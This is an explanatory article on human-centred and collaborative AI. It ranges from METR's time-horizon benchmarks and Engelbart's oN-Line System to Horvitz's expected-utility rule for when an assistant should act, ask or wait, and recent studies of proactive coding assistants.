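# Human-centred and collaborative alternatives to autonomous AI

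## AI that works alone and AI that works with people

Human-centred or collaborative AI is a family of research programmes that build computer systems to work with people on a task, learn from them, or make them better at it. The programmes go back to the 1960s, when the engineer Douglas Engelbart set up a laboratory to increase what people could do with a computer. They continue today in work on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from text to predict what comes next.

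The better-known part of the field instead follows the autonomy paradigm, the research aim of building systems that complete tasks without human participation and measuring progress by how well they do so. How researchers measure progress matters as much as what they build, because they tend to improve whatever number they report. The researchers who coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a conference at Dartmouth in 1956 proposed that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a book critical of the AI industry, describes the end point of that ambition as a machine that could join a team indefinitely and do the whole job itself.

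### How far a model gets alone

The number that now gets the most attention comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR's chart has become an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and AI companies compete for the top score. The chart plots the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. (An agent is a program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.)

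METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the agent's probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

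log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log h − log t)

h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is one half. If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so in this case the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people misread it as how long an agent keeps running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third,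 and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's estimates have risen steeply. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the method, gave about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. But the journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little left to set an upper limit on the estimate, and METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the suite was "nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. It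 is therefore safer to read the Mythos estimate as a rough minimum.

In November 2026, METR published an update that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

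The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the chart covers only software tasks. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps and look the same on the chart.

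Internal data from AI companies suggest that agents do worse on ordinary work than on benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, working alone, succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used similar figures to estimate how long a real task can be for an agent to succeed 80% of the time. He arrived at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. Horizons extrapolated from the benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

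Part of that gap probably depends on whose working time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies, the messiness of real work would account for the remaining factor of three or four, which is still large but much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

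The more important limit here is that METR's tasks involve no other people. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which includes automatic scoring and the absence of other agents to coordinate or compete with. This is reasonable for a test of solo performance, but it means that two models can have the same horizon even if only one of them explains its work, asks sensible questions and takes correction.

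### Automation, augmentation and synergy

To find out whether a system helps people, researchers have to test people using it and decide what to compare their performance with. Automation means a machine does a task in place of a person. Augmentation means a person does better with the machine than alone. Synergy, which some researchers call complementarity, means the person and machine together do better than either does alone.

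Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and gets 70 right, a program gets 80 right, and the doctor with the program's advice gets 77 right. This is augmentation, because the doctor does better with the advice than without it, but it isn't synergy, because the program alone does better than the two together. A hospital that cared only about this score would do best to let the program read the scans by itself.

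A competent doctor can make the program's results worse by overruling it when it is right. The program is wrong on 20 of the 100 scans. Suppose the doctor would have got 12 of those right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would then score 92. The doctor doesn't always know, and she overrules the program correctly on 7 scans and wrongly on 10, so the score falls from 80 to 77. Synergy therefore requires that the person be right in places where the machine is wrong, and that the pair be able to tell which places those are. Experiments show that real pairs often fail at this.

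*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, compared people working with two different Anthropic models. METR randomly assigned each participant one of the models and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result is useful for choosing between the models, but it doesn't show whether people working with either model did better than a person alone or the model alone.

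### Levels of automation

Engineers were grading machines by how much they do alone long before language models existed. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a list of ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. This made the scale more flexible, because a system can automate some stages and not others. A cockpit weather radar, for example, gathers information automatically but leaves the choice of route to the pilot, while an airbag automates all four stages.

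The Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars is a familiar descendant. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 the car handles a specific function, such as steering or accelerating. At level 2 the driver can take hands and feet off the controls, and at level 3 the car takes over safety-critical functions under certain conditions. A level 4 car performs all those functions in certain areas and weather, and a level 5 car drives as well as a person everywhere. Each step up transfers some control from the driver to the car.

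In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) thinks this one-dimensional picture has done damage, because it suggests to designers that more automation must mean less human control and that full autonomy should be the goal of development. He admits that he printed the picture in one of his own textbooks. He also cites doubts from people who might be expected to defend the levels. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected, and a 2012 report of the US Defense Science Board judged the levels attractive but unproductive as a basis for planning development.

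The scale is right for any single decision, though. For example, either the driver applies the brakes or the car does. The scale works less well for most tasks, because they contain many decisions.

### Two dimensions instead of one

In early 1997, Shneiderman held a series of public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that use information about a user's interests to act without being asked, while Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and direct. In his 2020 framework, he developed this preference into a chart with automation on one axis and human control on the other, each running from low to high.

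High automation with low human control suits jobs for which people are too slow, such as inflating an airbag, which has to happen before the driver could decide anything. High human control with low automation suits things people do for their own sake, such as playing the piano, where the pleasure lies in getting better at it. A mousetrap has low automation and low human control. *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman's essay for general readers in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the digital camera as an example of high automation with high human control. The camera uses plenty of AI, but the photographer still gets the picture they want.

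A camera shows how automation and human control can go together. A photograph depends on dozens of choices. The camera makes the ones that most photographers are happy to give up, such as focus and exposure, while the photographer still chooses the subject, the framing and the moment. The photographer makes fewer of the choices but has more control over the result. Shneiderman and the defenders of the older scale can both be right about the camera, because he judges control by the result and they judge it by how many choices are left to the person.

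High automation combined with high human control is not always the goal, and Shneiderman warns against too much of either. His example of too much automation is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers were so sure the system could not fail that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, which is why an interlock on jet engines stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman expects computers to take over more tasks once the surroundings become standard and predictable, as in a lift shaft, but the framework does not specify in advance which tasks will stop needing a person's control.

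The framework's axes also have no units, so there is no agreed way to test a designer's claim that a product gives users a high degree of control. Some researchers who share Shneiderman's dislike of the single scale disagree with his conclusions. Matthew Johnson and colleagues (2014) propose treating computers as partners in joint activity, but Shneiderman rejects this and insists that computers are tools.

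### Four questions

Labels such as "tool", "partner" and "human-centred" are a poor guide to what a system does. Readers can learn more by asking who sets the goal, who acts, who learns, and how the researchers measure success.

In a METR test, METR's staff set the goal before the run begins, and only the agent acts. The six runs on each task are independent, so nobody learns from one attempt to the next, and the score measures only the agent's performance. With the camera, the photographer sets the goal and may change it halfway through, and both the photographer and the camera act. The photographer improves with practice, but an ordinary camera does not. The work succeeds if it produces a picture the photographer wanted.

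The answers to these questions can vary independently. A program may act only on a person's orders yet learn nothing from that person over years of use, while another may act almost entirely by itself but still be trying to learn the goal from its user. The question about measurement needs the most care, because "the system helped" can mean that people scored higher than they did unaided, that they also scored higher than the machine alone, or only that they said they liked it.

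## Engelbart's augmentation laboratory

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made an early and influential case for computers that work alongside people, drawing on a record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did during the hours he thought of as work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six sets of measurements of how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating to make the data comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds.

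Licklider studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but his figure still gives a rough idea of what a computer could offer. If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, he would have finished the same work in 15% of the time. No real machine could save that much time, because somebody has to tell it which graph to plot. But Licklider noticed that he chose which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was manageable, so doing that work faster would also change which questions he asked.

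Licklider proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot graphs and run simulations between a person's decisions. People would also handle rare events that nobody had programmed for. He contrasted this with the large control systems of his day, which had begun as attempts at full automation. Their operators were there to help the machine, mainly by doing whatever engineers had found infeasible to automate.

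A partnership also needed a much quicker exchange between person and computer, which designers of today's live-interaction models are again trying to achieve. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem one day, spends the next with a programmer, and gets 47 seconds of calculation the following week, when the battle is already over. Computers were too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so he looked to time-sharing, in which one machine divides its time among many users.

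Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most things, and he regarded the partnership as an interim stage. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". His case required the interim to last only long enough to justify the effort of building for it, so it did not depend on people staying ahead of machines for ever.

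### Improving the person and the tools together

Engelbart, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) for improving the whole system formed by a trained person and everything that person has learned to use. He called this the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology, in which he is trained. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language includes the concepts people use to divide up the world as well as the words for them, and methodology means the procedures people use to organise their work. Training gives people the skill to use the other three.

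In the version published a year later, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. This included finding solutions faster, finding better ones and solving problems that were previously out of reach.

To show why the parts belong together, Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy any printed passage by sweeping over it. Besides saving retyping, the device would make drafts easy to rearrange, so a writer could put thoughts down in any order and sort them afterwards. The writer could also keep more elaborate files, because updating them would take little effort. A change in one low-level skill makes it worthwhile to change many other habits, so an engineer who improves only the machine may miss much of the gain. Engelbart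 thought no existing theory could predict how the whole system would perform, and concluded that researchers would have to experiment.

Engelbart also suspected that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. Since he couldn't easily improve on the pencil, he tested the idea in reverse by tying one to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, and anyone who hurried had to make the letters larger. Writing out a passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm. Engelbart asked how civilisation would have developed if this had been the best writing tool. He thought record-keeping for commerce and government would have taken a different form, and that people would have been discouraged from doing calculations or writing down long, careful arguments.

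The brick experiment directly showed only that a bad tool makes writing harder. Engelbart inferred that it also affects thought, which is reasonable for any thinking that people do on paper. Someone who finds every line tiring will write fewer drafts and check fewer calculations. Licklider had likewise noticed himself avoiding problems that needed too much plotting.

### The oN-Line System

Engelbart's laboratory spent the next several years building a computer system along these lines, the oN-Line System, or NLS. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) described the version then coming into service, after five years of development on three earlier computers. One time-sharing computer ran 12 display consoles, ten of them normally in the researchers' offices. Each console had a television monitor, a keyboard, a mouse and a handset with five keys. Users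 typed on the handset by pressing its keys in 31 different combinations, enough for the alphabet.

The handset was slower than a keyboard for ordinary typing, and users tended to switch to the keyboard for anything longer than about ten characters. But with the handset, they could enter short commands with one hand while moving the mouse with the other. Engelbart and English estimated that people needed about five hours of practice before the handset was worth using.

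NLS stored text as numbered statements arranged in an outline. A user could link one statement to another and jump between them. A user could also choose to see only the top two levels of the outline, only the first line of each statement, or only the statements that contained certain words. A skilled user might change these settings several times in a few seconds. The laboratory also fitted out a meeting room where 20 people could look at the same file. One person controlled the system, and the others had mice that moved an arrow on the shared display.

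In February 1969, the managing editor of the magazine Electronic Design described the laboratory's goal as letting people use the computer as an "intellectual partner" (Haavind, 1969). By Shneiderman's standards, though, NLS was a tool. The user set the goal, gave every command and did the learning, because the program did not adapt to the person. NLS also couldn't answer questions, an ability that Engelbart and English thought would be a great help in studying a file.

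Engelbart showed NLS in public on 9 December 1968, at a computer conference in San Francisco. Charles Irby attended the 90-minute session without knowing what to expect, and recalled in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby* that he was "completely blown away". Afterwards he found William English, the engineer who seemed to be in charge of the technical side, and offered to help. The demonstration showed the audience that editing text on a screen in real time was practical, at a time when many programmers still handed in punched cards and waited for results. But the demonstrators were some of the most practised users in the world, and the audience could not tell how long it would take anyone else to learn to work like that.

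### Bootstrapping

Engelbart and English called their staff a "bootstrap" group because it used its own tools to build better ones. The researchers wrote their programs, plans and reports on NLS, found out what slowed them down, and changed it, so that each improvement would help them produce the next one faster. Engelbart had planned something like this from the start. The research recommendations in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) include sections headed "Whom to augment first" and "Basic regenerative feature". Better tools for toolmakers may have wider benefits than better tools for accountants, because they may also speed up work on all the tools that follow.

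This arrangement is good for finding faults, since the people who suffer from them can fix them, but it is a poor test of whether a system is good, because the researchers were also the experimental subjects and had designed what they were judging. Engelbart and English reported that readers disliked text in numbered statements at first and then came to prefer it to ordinary text. That may be true, but people who write in a format every day can come to prefer it simply because they are used to it. Bootstrapping also shaped NLS around one kind of work. Engelbart and English acknowledged that it reflected the needs of a team developing computer systems, though they hoped to transfer its principles to other professions.

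### The pointing-device experiment

The laboratory was more rigorous about pointing devices. In *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation*, English, Engelbart and Berman (1967) compared five of them for selecting text on a screen. They tested a light pen held up to the display, a joystick with two modes of control, the Grafacon (a pivoting arm made for tracing curves), a lever worked by the knee, and their own mouse, a small wooden case on two wheels.

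When a target appeared, the person struck the space bar with the right hand, reached for the device, moved the cursor to the target and pressed a switch. The researchers included the space bar because a real user would usually be typing just before pointing. It also let them time the reach for the device separately from the cursor movement. The target was either one character or a five-character "word", in the middle of a block of x's.

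Eight people who already knew the system practised with each device for about two minutes and then selected 32 targets of each kind. They later repeated the devices in reverse order, for a total of 128 selections per device. Each person started with a different device so that practice and fatigue would not consistently favour any one device. Three newcomers made 80 selections with each device without practising first.

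The researchers timed each attempt until the person hit the right target, then added a penalty for mistakes:

adjusted time = t (1 + 0.3e)

Here t is the average time for a device and e is its error rate. The 0.3 stands for the keystroke needed to cancel a wrong selection, which took about 30% of the average time. If a device took two seconds on average and produced one error in ten selections, its adjusted time would be 2.06 seconds.

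Experienced users were faster and more accurate with the mouse than with any other device they tried. Newcomers were fastest with the knee control and did better with the light pen than with the mouse. The joystick was the slowest and least accurate device for both groups. The knee control did well largely because nobody had to reach for it, and its lead shrank when the researchers subtracted reaching time from the other devices' totals. The light pen was easy to understand because people naturally point at what they want, but holding it up to the screen was tiring.

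English and colleagues concluded that designers cannot judge such devices by their appeal to inexperienced users. This fits Engelbart's view that training is part of the system, since the best device for a beginner may be wrong for someone who uses it every day. The evidence is thin, because the study tested only three newcomers and some of the experienced users had often used the devices before. The knee control arrived too late for the main test with the experienced group, although a few later checks suggested that this group was slower with it than with the mouse.

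The researchers pointed out faults in the particular joystick and light pen they had used, and warned against applying the ranking to whole classes of device. A year later Engelbart and English reported that the mouse had proved better than a light pen or a joystick, and did not mention the newcomers. Card, English and Burr (1978) criticised the 1967 study for ignoring the distance to the target and giving no measure of how much the results varied. The criticism about distance is a little unfair, because the 1967 team had looked for an effect of distance and found no significant correlation. The missing measure of variation is a more serious problem, because the study had only 11 participants.

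### Decline and influence

Government contracts funded the laboratory. *Study For The Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1967), one of its project reports, lists the Air Force and NASA among the sponsors, and the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was another. This funding shrank in the early 1970s. Several of the staff, including English, left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, known as PARC, partly because they disagreed with Engelbart about what to build. He wanted a powerful shared system for trained teams, while many younger researchers preferred a separate computer for each person that was easy to learn. Later in the decade SRI passed NLS to the company Tymshare, which was selling it as AUGMENT by the time Engelbart published *Authorship Provisions in Augment* (1984).

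The laboratory's ideas had more success elsewhere. According to the book *Designing Interactions*, NLS moved to PARC with members of the team and became the foundation of the Alto, an early computer with a graphical interface. Myers (1998) traces the mouse from NLS through PARC to commercial products. Editing on the screen, links between documents and shared work on one file have also become common.

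Neither the five-key handset nor the expectation that users would train caught on. In an interview with Electronics (1969), Engelbart compared computers with cars, which depend on a vast support network of roads, traffic rules, filling stations and mechanics. He thought commercial computers had nothing similar. Personal computers later spread without most of the support he had in mind. Manufacturers sold the machines and mostly left buyers to work out methods for using them.

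They had a sensible reason for this. Customers can tell in a shop whether a machine is easy to start using, but not how well they would work with it after a hundred hours of practice. A system that people give up on in the first week also doesn't augment anyone. But designers then choose what suits beginners, which English and colleagues had warned against.

It would be easier to say how much was lost if the laboratory had measured what NLS did for its users' work. English and colleagues wrote that the value of a pointing device lay in the improvement it brought to higher-level performance. Yet the laboratory never compared people using NLS with similar people solving the same problems without it. That is the comparison needed to show augmentation. (Synergy was not yet at issue, because NLS could not do any of this work alone.)

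Such a test would have been expensive with 12 consoles, and a short one could have been misleading. On Engelbart's theory, the gains may come only after people have reorganised their methods around a tool, so an afternoon's trial would miss them. But this also makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can answer that any group showing no improvement needed more practice. To prevent this, researchers would have to decide in advance how much training is enough.

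## LookOut and the question of when a program should act

Engelbart's NLS acted only when someone gave it a command. By the 1990s, researchers could build programs that monitored what a person was doing and offered to help. Such a program saves effort if it correctly predicts what the person wants, but is otherwise a nuisance. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated how much software should do without being told.

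Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result at once and can reverse it. One of his examples plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days each had waited for a decision on treatment. Some of the points formed lines, which looked like a bug in the program. Clicking on them showed that they were drug cases from one county, all brought in on the same day and decided together. Shneiderman thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every pattern that people can see. His main concern, though, was responsibility, because he believed people can answer for their decisions only if they feel in control of the software.

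Maes replied that the World Wide Web was too large and changeable for anyone to lay out on a screen, and that most of its users had no training. Some tasks aren't worth a person's time however good the interface is. She said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. Her group had built agents that traded second-hand goods for their owners. A student could tell one to ask $12 for a CD, accept as little as $9, and hold out for most of two months before lowering the price.

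By the end, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted programs that adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to their choice of problems, since Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data and she designed for casual users of the Web. She also deliberately chose tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a web page. Neither explained how a program should decide whether to act when mistakes do more harm.

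### Waiting, asking or acting

Two years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed an answer in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He argued for mixed initiative, a design in which either the person or the program may start an action or ask a question. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program.

When a user opened an email, LookOut used the text to estimate the probability p that the user would want to look at the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team had initially trained its classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then either did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or searched the message for a date and time and filled in an appointment for the user to correct or save. Inferring goals from behaviour is also central to assistance games, a later and more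 general approach.

Horvitz based the choice on expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If acting is worth a when the user wants an entry and b when the user doesn't, its expected utility is:

pa + (1 − p)b

The program does the same calculation for asking and for doing nothing, then picks the option with the highest total. The values below are invented for illustration.

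| Option | User wants an entry | User doesn't want one | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2p |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6p |

Acting is the best option if the user wants the entry and the worst if not, while asking is second-best either way. When p is low, doing nothing has the highest expected utility. Asking has the same expected utility as doing nothing when 1 − 0.6p = 0.6 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.5. Acting has the same expected utility as asking when p = 0.6 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.75. The program should therefore do nothing below 0.5, ask between 0.5 and 0.75, and act above 0.75.

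If the program could not ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at p = 0.625. At that point, both options are worth 0.625 and asking is worth 0.725. Asking is most valuable there because it is least clear which of the other two options is right.

### How the thresholds move

If the user is busy and a question lowers utility by an extra 0.05, whatever the answer, the expected utility of asking falls to 0.55 + 0.2p. The program should now ask only when p is between about 0.56 and 0.69, a band half as wide as before. If a question lowers utility by an extra 0.1 instead, the band disappears and the program never asks. Oddly, at p = 0.7 the program would ask a user with time to spare, but if the user is busy it acts without asking.

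That may be wrong for some busy people, because being busy can change the other values too. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the probability needed for action. But someone in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help. If the value of doing nothing for a user who wants an entry falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the program should start asking at a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Screen size also matters, because on a large screen an unwanted appointment window covers less of what the user is reading. If this raises the value of a mistaken action from 0 to 0.2, the threshold for acting falls from 0.75 to about 0.67.

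The rule also works only if p is accurate. Half of LookOut's first training messages concerned scheduling, but the share in most inboxes is probably much lower. A score of 0.75 from evenly split training data means the text is three times as typical of scheduling messages as of others. If only one in ten messages in an inbox concerns scheduling, the others are nine times as common, so the odds are three to nine, a probability of 0.25. Unless the designers correct for this, the program will act when it should do nothing. LookOut recorded whether users opened the calendar soon after reading each message, and it could improve by retraining itself on the results.

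LookOut also judged each email separately, but twenty questions in a morning may be too many even if each one seems worthwhile by itself. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) addresses this for agents built on language models by evaluating how they use a limited budget of the user's attention over a whole task. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's choice to four options, adding help that the user can reject, such as a draft. It also argues that a lack of permission can't simply be weighed against the benefit of acting, because a large enough benefit would then justify acting without permission. This objection matters little when a program fills in a calendar entry that the user still has to save, but a great deal when it can spend money.

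### Horvitz's principles

Horvitz listed 12 principles for such systems. The first is that automation should offer real value over what people can do by hand. Several others follow from the calculations above. A program should account for its uncertainty about the user's goal, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and ask the user when the answer would settle an important doubt.

Other principles aim to make mistakes less harmful. Users should be able to start or dismiss the help easily and finish the job themselves. A program that is unsure should also attempt less, so if LookOut could not identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week. Reducing the harm of a wrong guess lowers the threshold for action, so a program with good direct manipulation can act on weaker evidence. Horvitz therefore had a practical reason to combine the direct manipulation Shneiderman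 wanted with the software agents Maes wanted.

Horvitz also wanted LookOut to have the tact of a good butler. His team measured how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that the time rose nonlinearly with the length of the message. LookOut used this to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. In one mode, an animated character asked LookOut's questions aloud. It nodded and vanished if the user said "go away", and stayed longer if the user said "hmmm". Horvitz reported no comparison of people scheduling with and without LookOut, so his paper explains how a program can decide when to act but doesn't show how much time LookOut saved.

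### The Office Assistant

Microsoft had by then sold a much more intrusive assistant to the public. It grew out of Lumiere, a project that Horvitz and colleagues began in 1993 to infer what help people needed, based on their actions and the words they typed. Microsoft's page on *The Lumiere Project* describes it as an early use of probability and expected utility to assist computer users. A related patent, *Intelligent user assistance facility for a software program*, describes a version that offered help depending on how important the help seemed and on a threshold set by the user. It also kept a profile of the user's competence and adjusted its help to match.

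In January 1997, the month of the first debate between Shneiderman and Maes, Microsoft released the Office Assistant as part of Office 97. Its best-known character was a paperclip called Clippy. The Assistant used parts of Lumiere but left out much of the reasoning about when to offer help. It became notorious for interrupting people with help they did not want. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and later removed it.

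Clippy did not properly apply Horvitz's rule, so it is weak evidence against the rule, even though people often cite it as proof that software should not offer help unasked. Applying the rule properly might not have saved Clippy, though. If a program's guesses about what people want are poor, a realistic estimate of p will seldom be high enough to justify an interruption, and the program will mostly stay silent. The animated character may also have annoyed some people whenever it appeared. Shneiderman had criticised such characters in the debate, citing Bob, an earlier Microsoft product with a "social" interface that had failed.

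### Eighteen guidelines

Horvitz also co-authored *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), in which Amershi, Weld, Vorvoreanu and colleagues tried to condense two decades of such advice into rules that designers could use. According to Jude (2020), they collected 168 possible guidelines from AI products, public articles and research papers, grouped them into 35 concepts, and cut these to 20. They then tested the list in a modified heuristic evaluation, a method in which reviewers check an interface against a set of rules. In a further study, 49 design practitioners tested the guidelines against 20 popular AI products. The final list has 18 guidelines, which Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* groups by when they apply: at first use, during use, when the system is wrong, and over time.

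Several of the 18 guidelines restate Horvitz's principles in a few words. Designers should, for example, time services based on context and make unwanted help easy to dismiss. The practitioners' study supported the guidelines' relevance to a wide range of products, but it did not test whether people work better with products that follow them. "Time services based on context" is easier to remember than a pair of thresholds, but it gives a designer no way to decide whether a particular interruption is worth making.

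### Interrupting programmers

Language models can offer far more varied help than Clippy could. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) reports a controlled study in which 65 students wrote Python code. In random order, each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, which answered only when asked, and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions unasked.

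The standard version waited until the student had stopped typing for five seconds, then offered up to three suggestions, no more than once every 20 seconds. It also responded at once when the code produced an error. A second version could show how each suggestion would change the student's code. A third, persistent version offered five suggestions at a time and waited only five seconds between sets. The standard version raised the share of tests that the students' code passed by 18% over the ordinary assistant, and the other two raised it by about 12% each. 90% of students preferred the standard version to the ordinary assistant and 80% preferred the one with previews, but only 47% preferred the persistent one, which many found distracting or annoying despite getting more done with it.

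These figures do not isolate the effect of interrupting. Unlike the ordinary assistant, the ones that made suggestions could see the student's code, so some of the gain probably came from the extra information. The persistent version differed from the standard one in timing, but it also showed more suggestions, and the researchers had removed some of the instructions that guided the model.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at interruptions. They had 18 computer science students do three programming tasks, each with a different version of an assistant based on GPT-4, and varied the order. One version responded only to requests. The second also sent messages and edited code unasked, and the third did the same but showed its actions with its own cursor on the screen. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the disruption at 1.6 for the first version,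 4.6 for the second and 3.8 for the third. The cursor seemed to help, but the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Students took less time to make sense of each response when the assistant could act unasked, about 19 seconds instead of 35, but they did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

Pu and colleagues recorded 398 interventions that students had not asked for. Students used 212, ignored or missed 138, and found 48 disruptive. The rate of interventions that led to some engagement was highest, at 73%, just after a student had pasted in several lines of code, and was 67% just after a student had run their code. If engagement shows that the help was wanted, both rates are in the range where a program with the values in the table should ask before acting. Disruptions were about three times as common per interaction when students were writing code they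 had already planned as when they were debugging.

The assistant did worse when 30 seconds of inactivity prompted it to step in. Pu and colleagues had expected an idle student to be stuck or have attention to spare, but students said they were often thinking hard. Inactivity is also hard to interpret in writers. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) describes a system for story writers that offered help after 20 seconds without activity. Writers' ratings of expressiveness improved significantly, but most other measures did not, and participants complained about the timing.

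Even a program that interpreted pauses better would not suit everyone. Some students in Pu and colleagues' study welcomed unrequested help after a program error, while others feared it would introduce more errors. Horvitz had allowed for such differences by letting LookOut's users set the two thresholds.

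## Systems that people teach while using them

LookOut learned from its users by recording what they did after reading an email, whether or not they meant to teach it anything. In interactive machine learning, people teach the system deliberately, seeing what it has learned and correcting it in quick, repeated steps. Knox's lecture slides, *Interactive Machine Learning*, make intention part of the definition, so a shop that bases recommendations on its customers' past purchases would not qualify.

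### Painting corrections in Crayons

Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University set out the idea in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003) and built a program called Crayons to try it. Crayons was for designers who wanted a computer to respond to movements in front of a camera. This requires a classifier, here a program that assigns each pixel of an image to a category such as "skin" or "background". Fails and Olsen reported in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* that adjusting a classifier by hand could take weeks or months.

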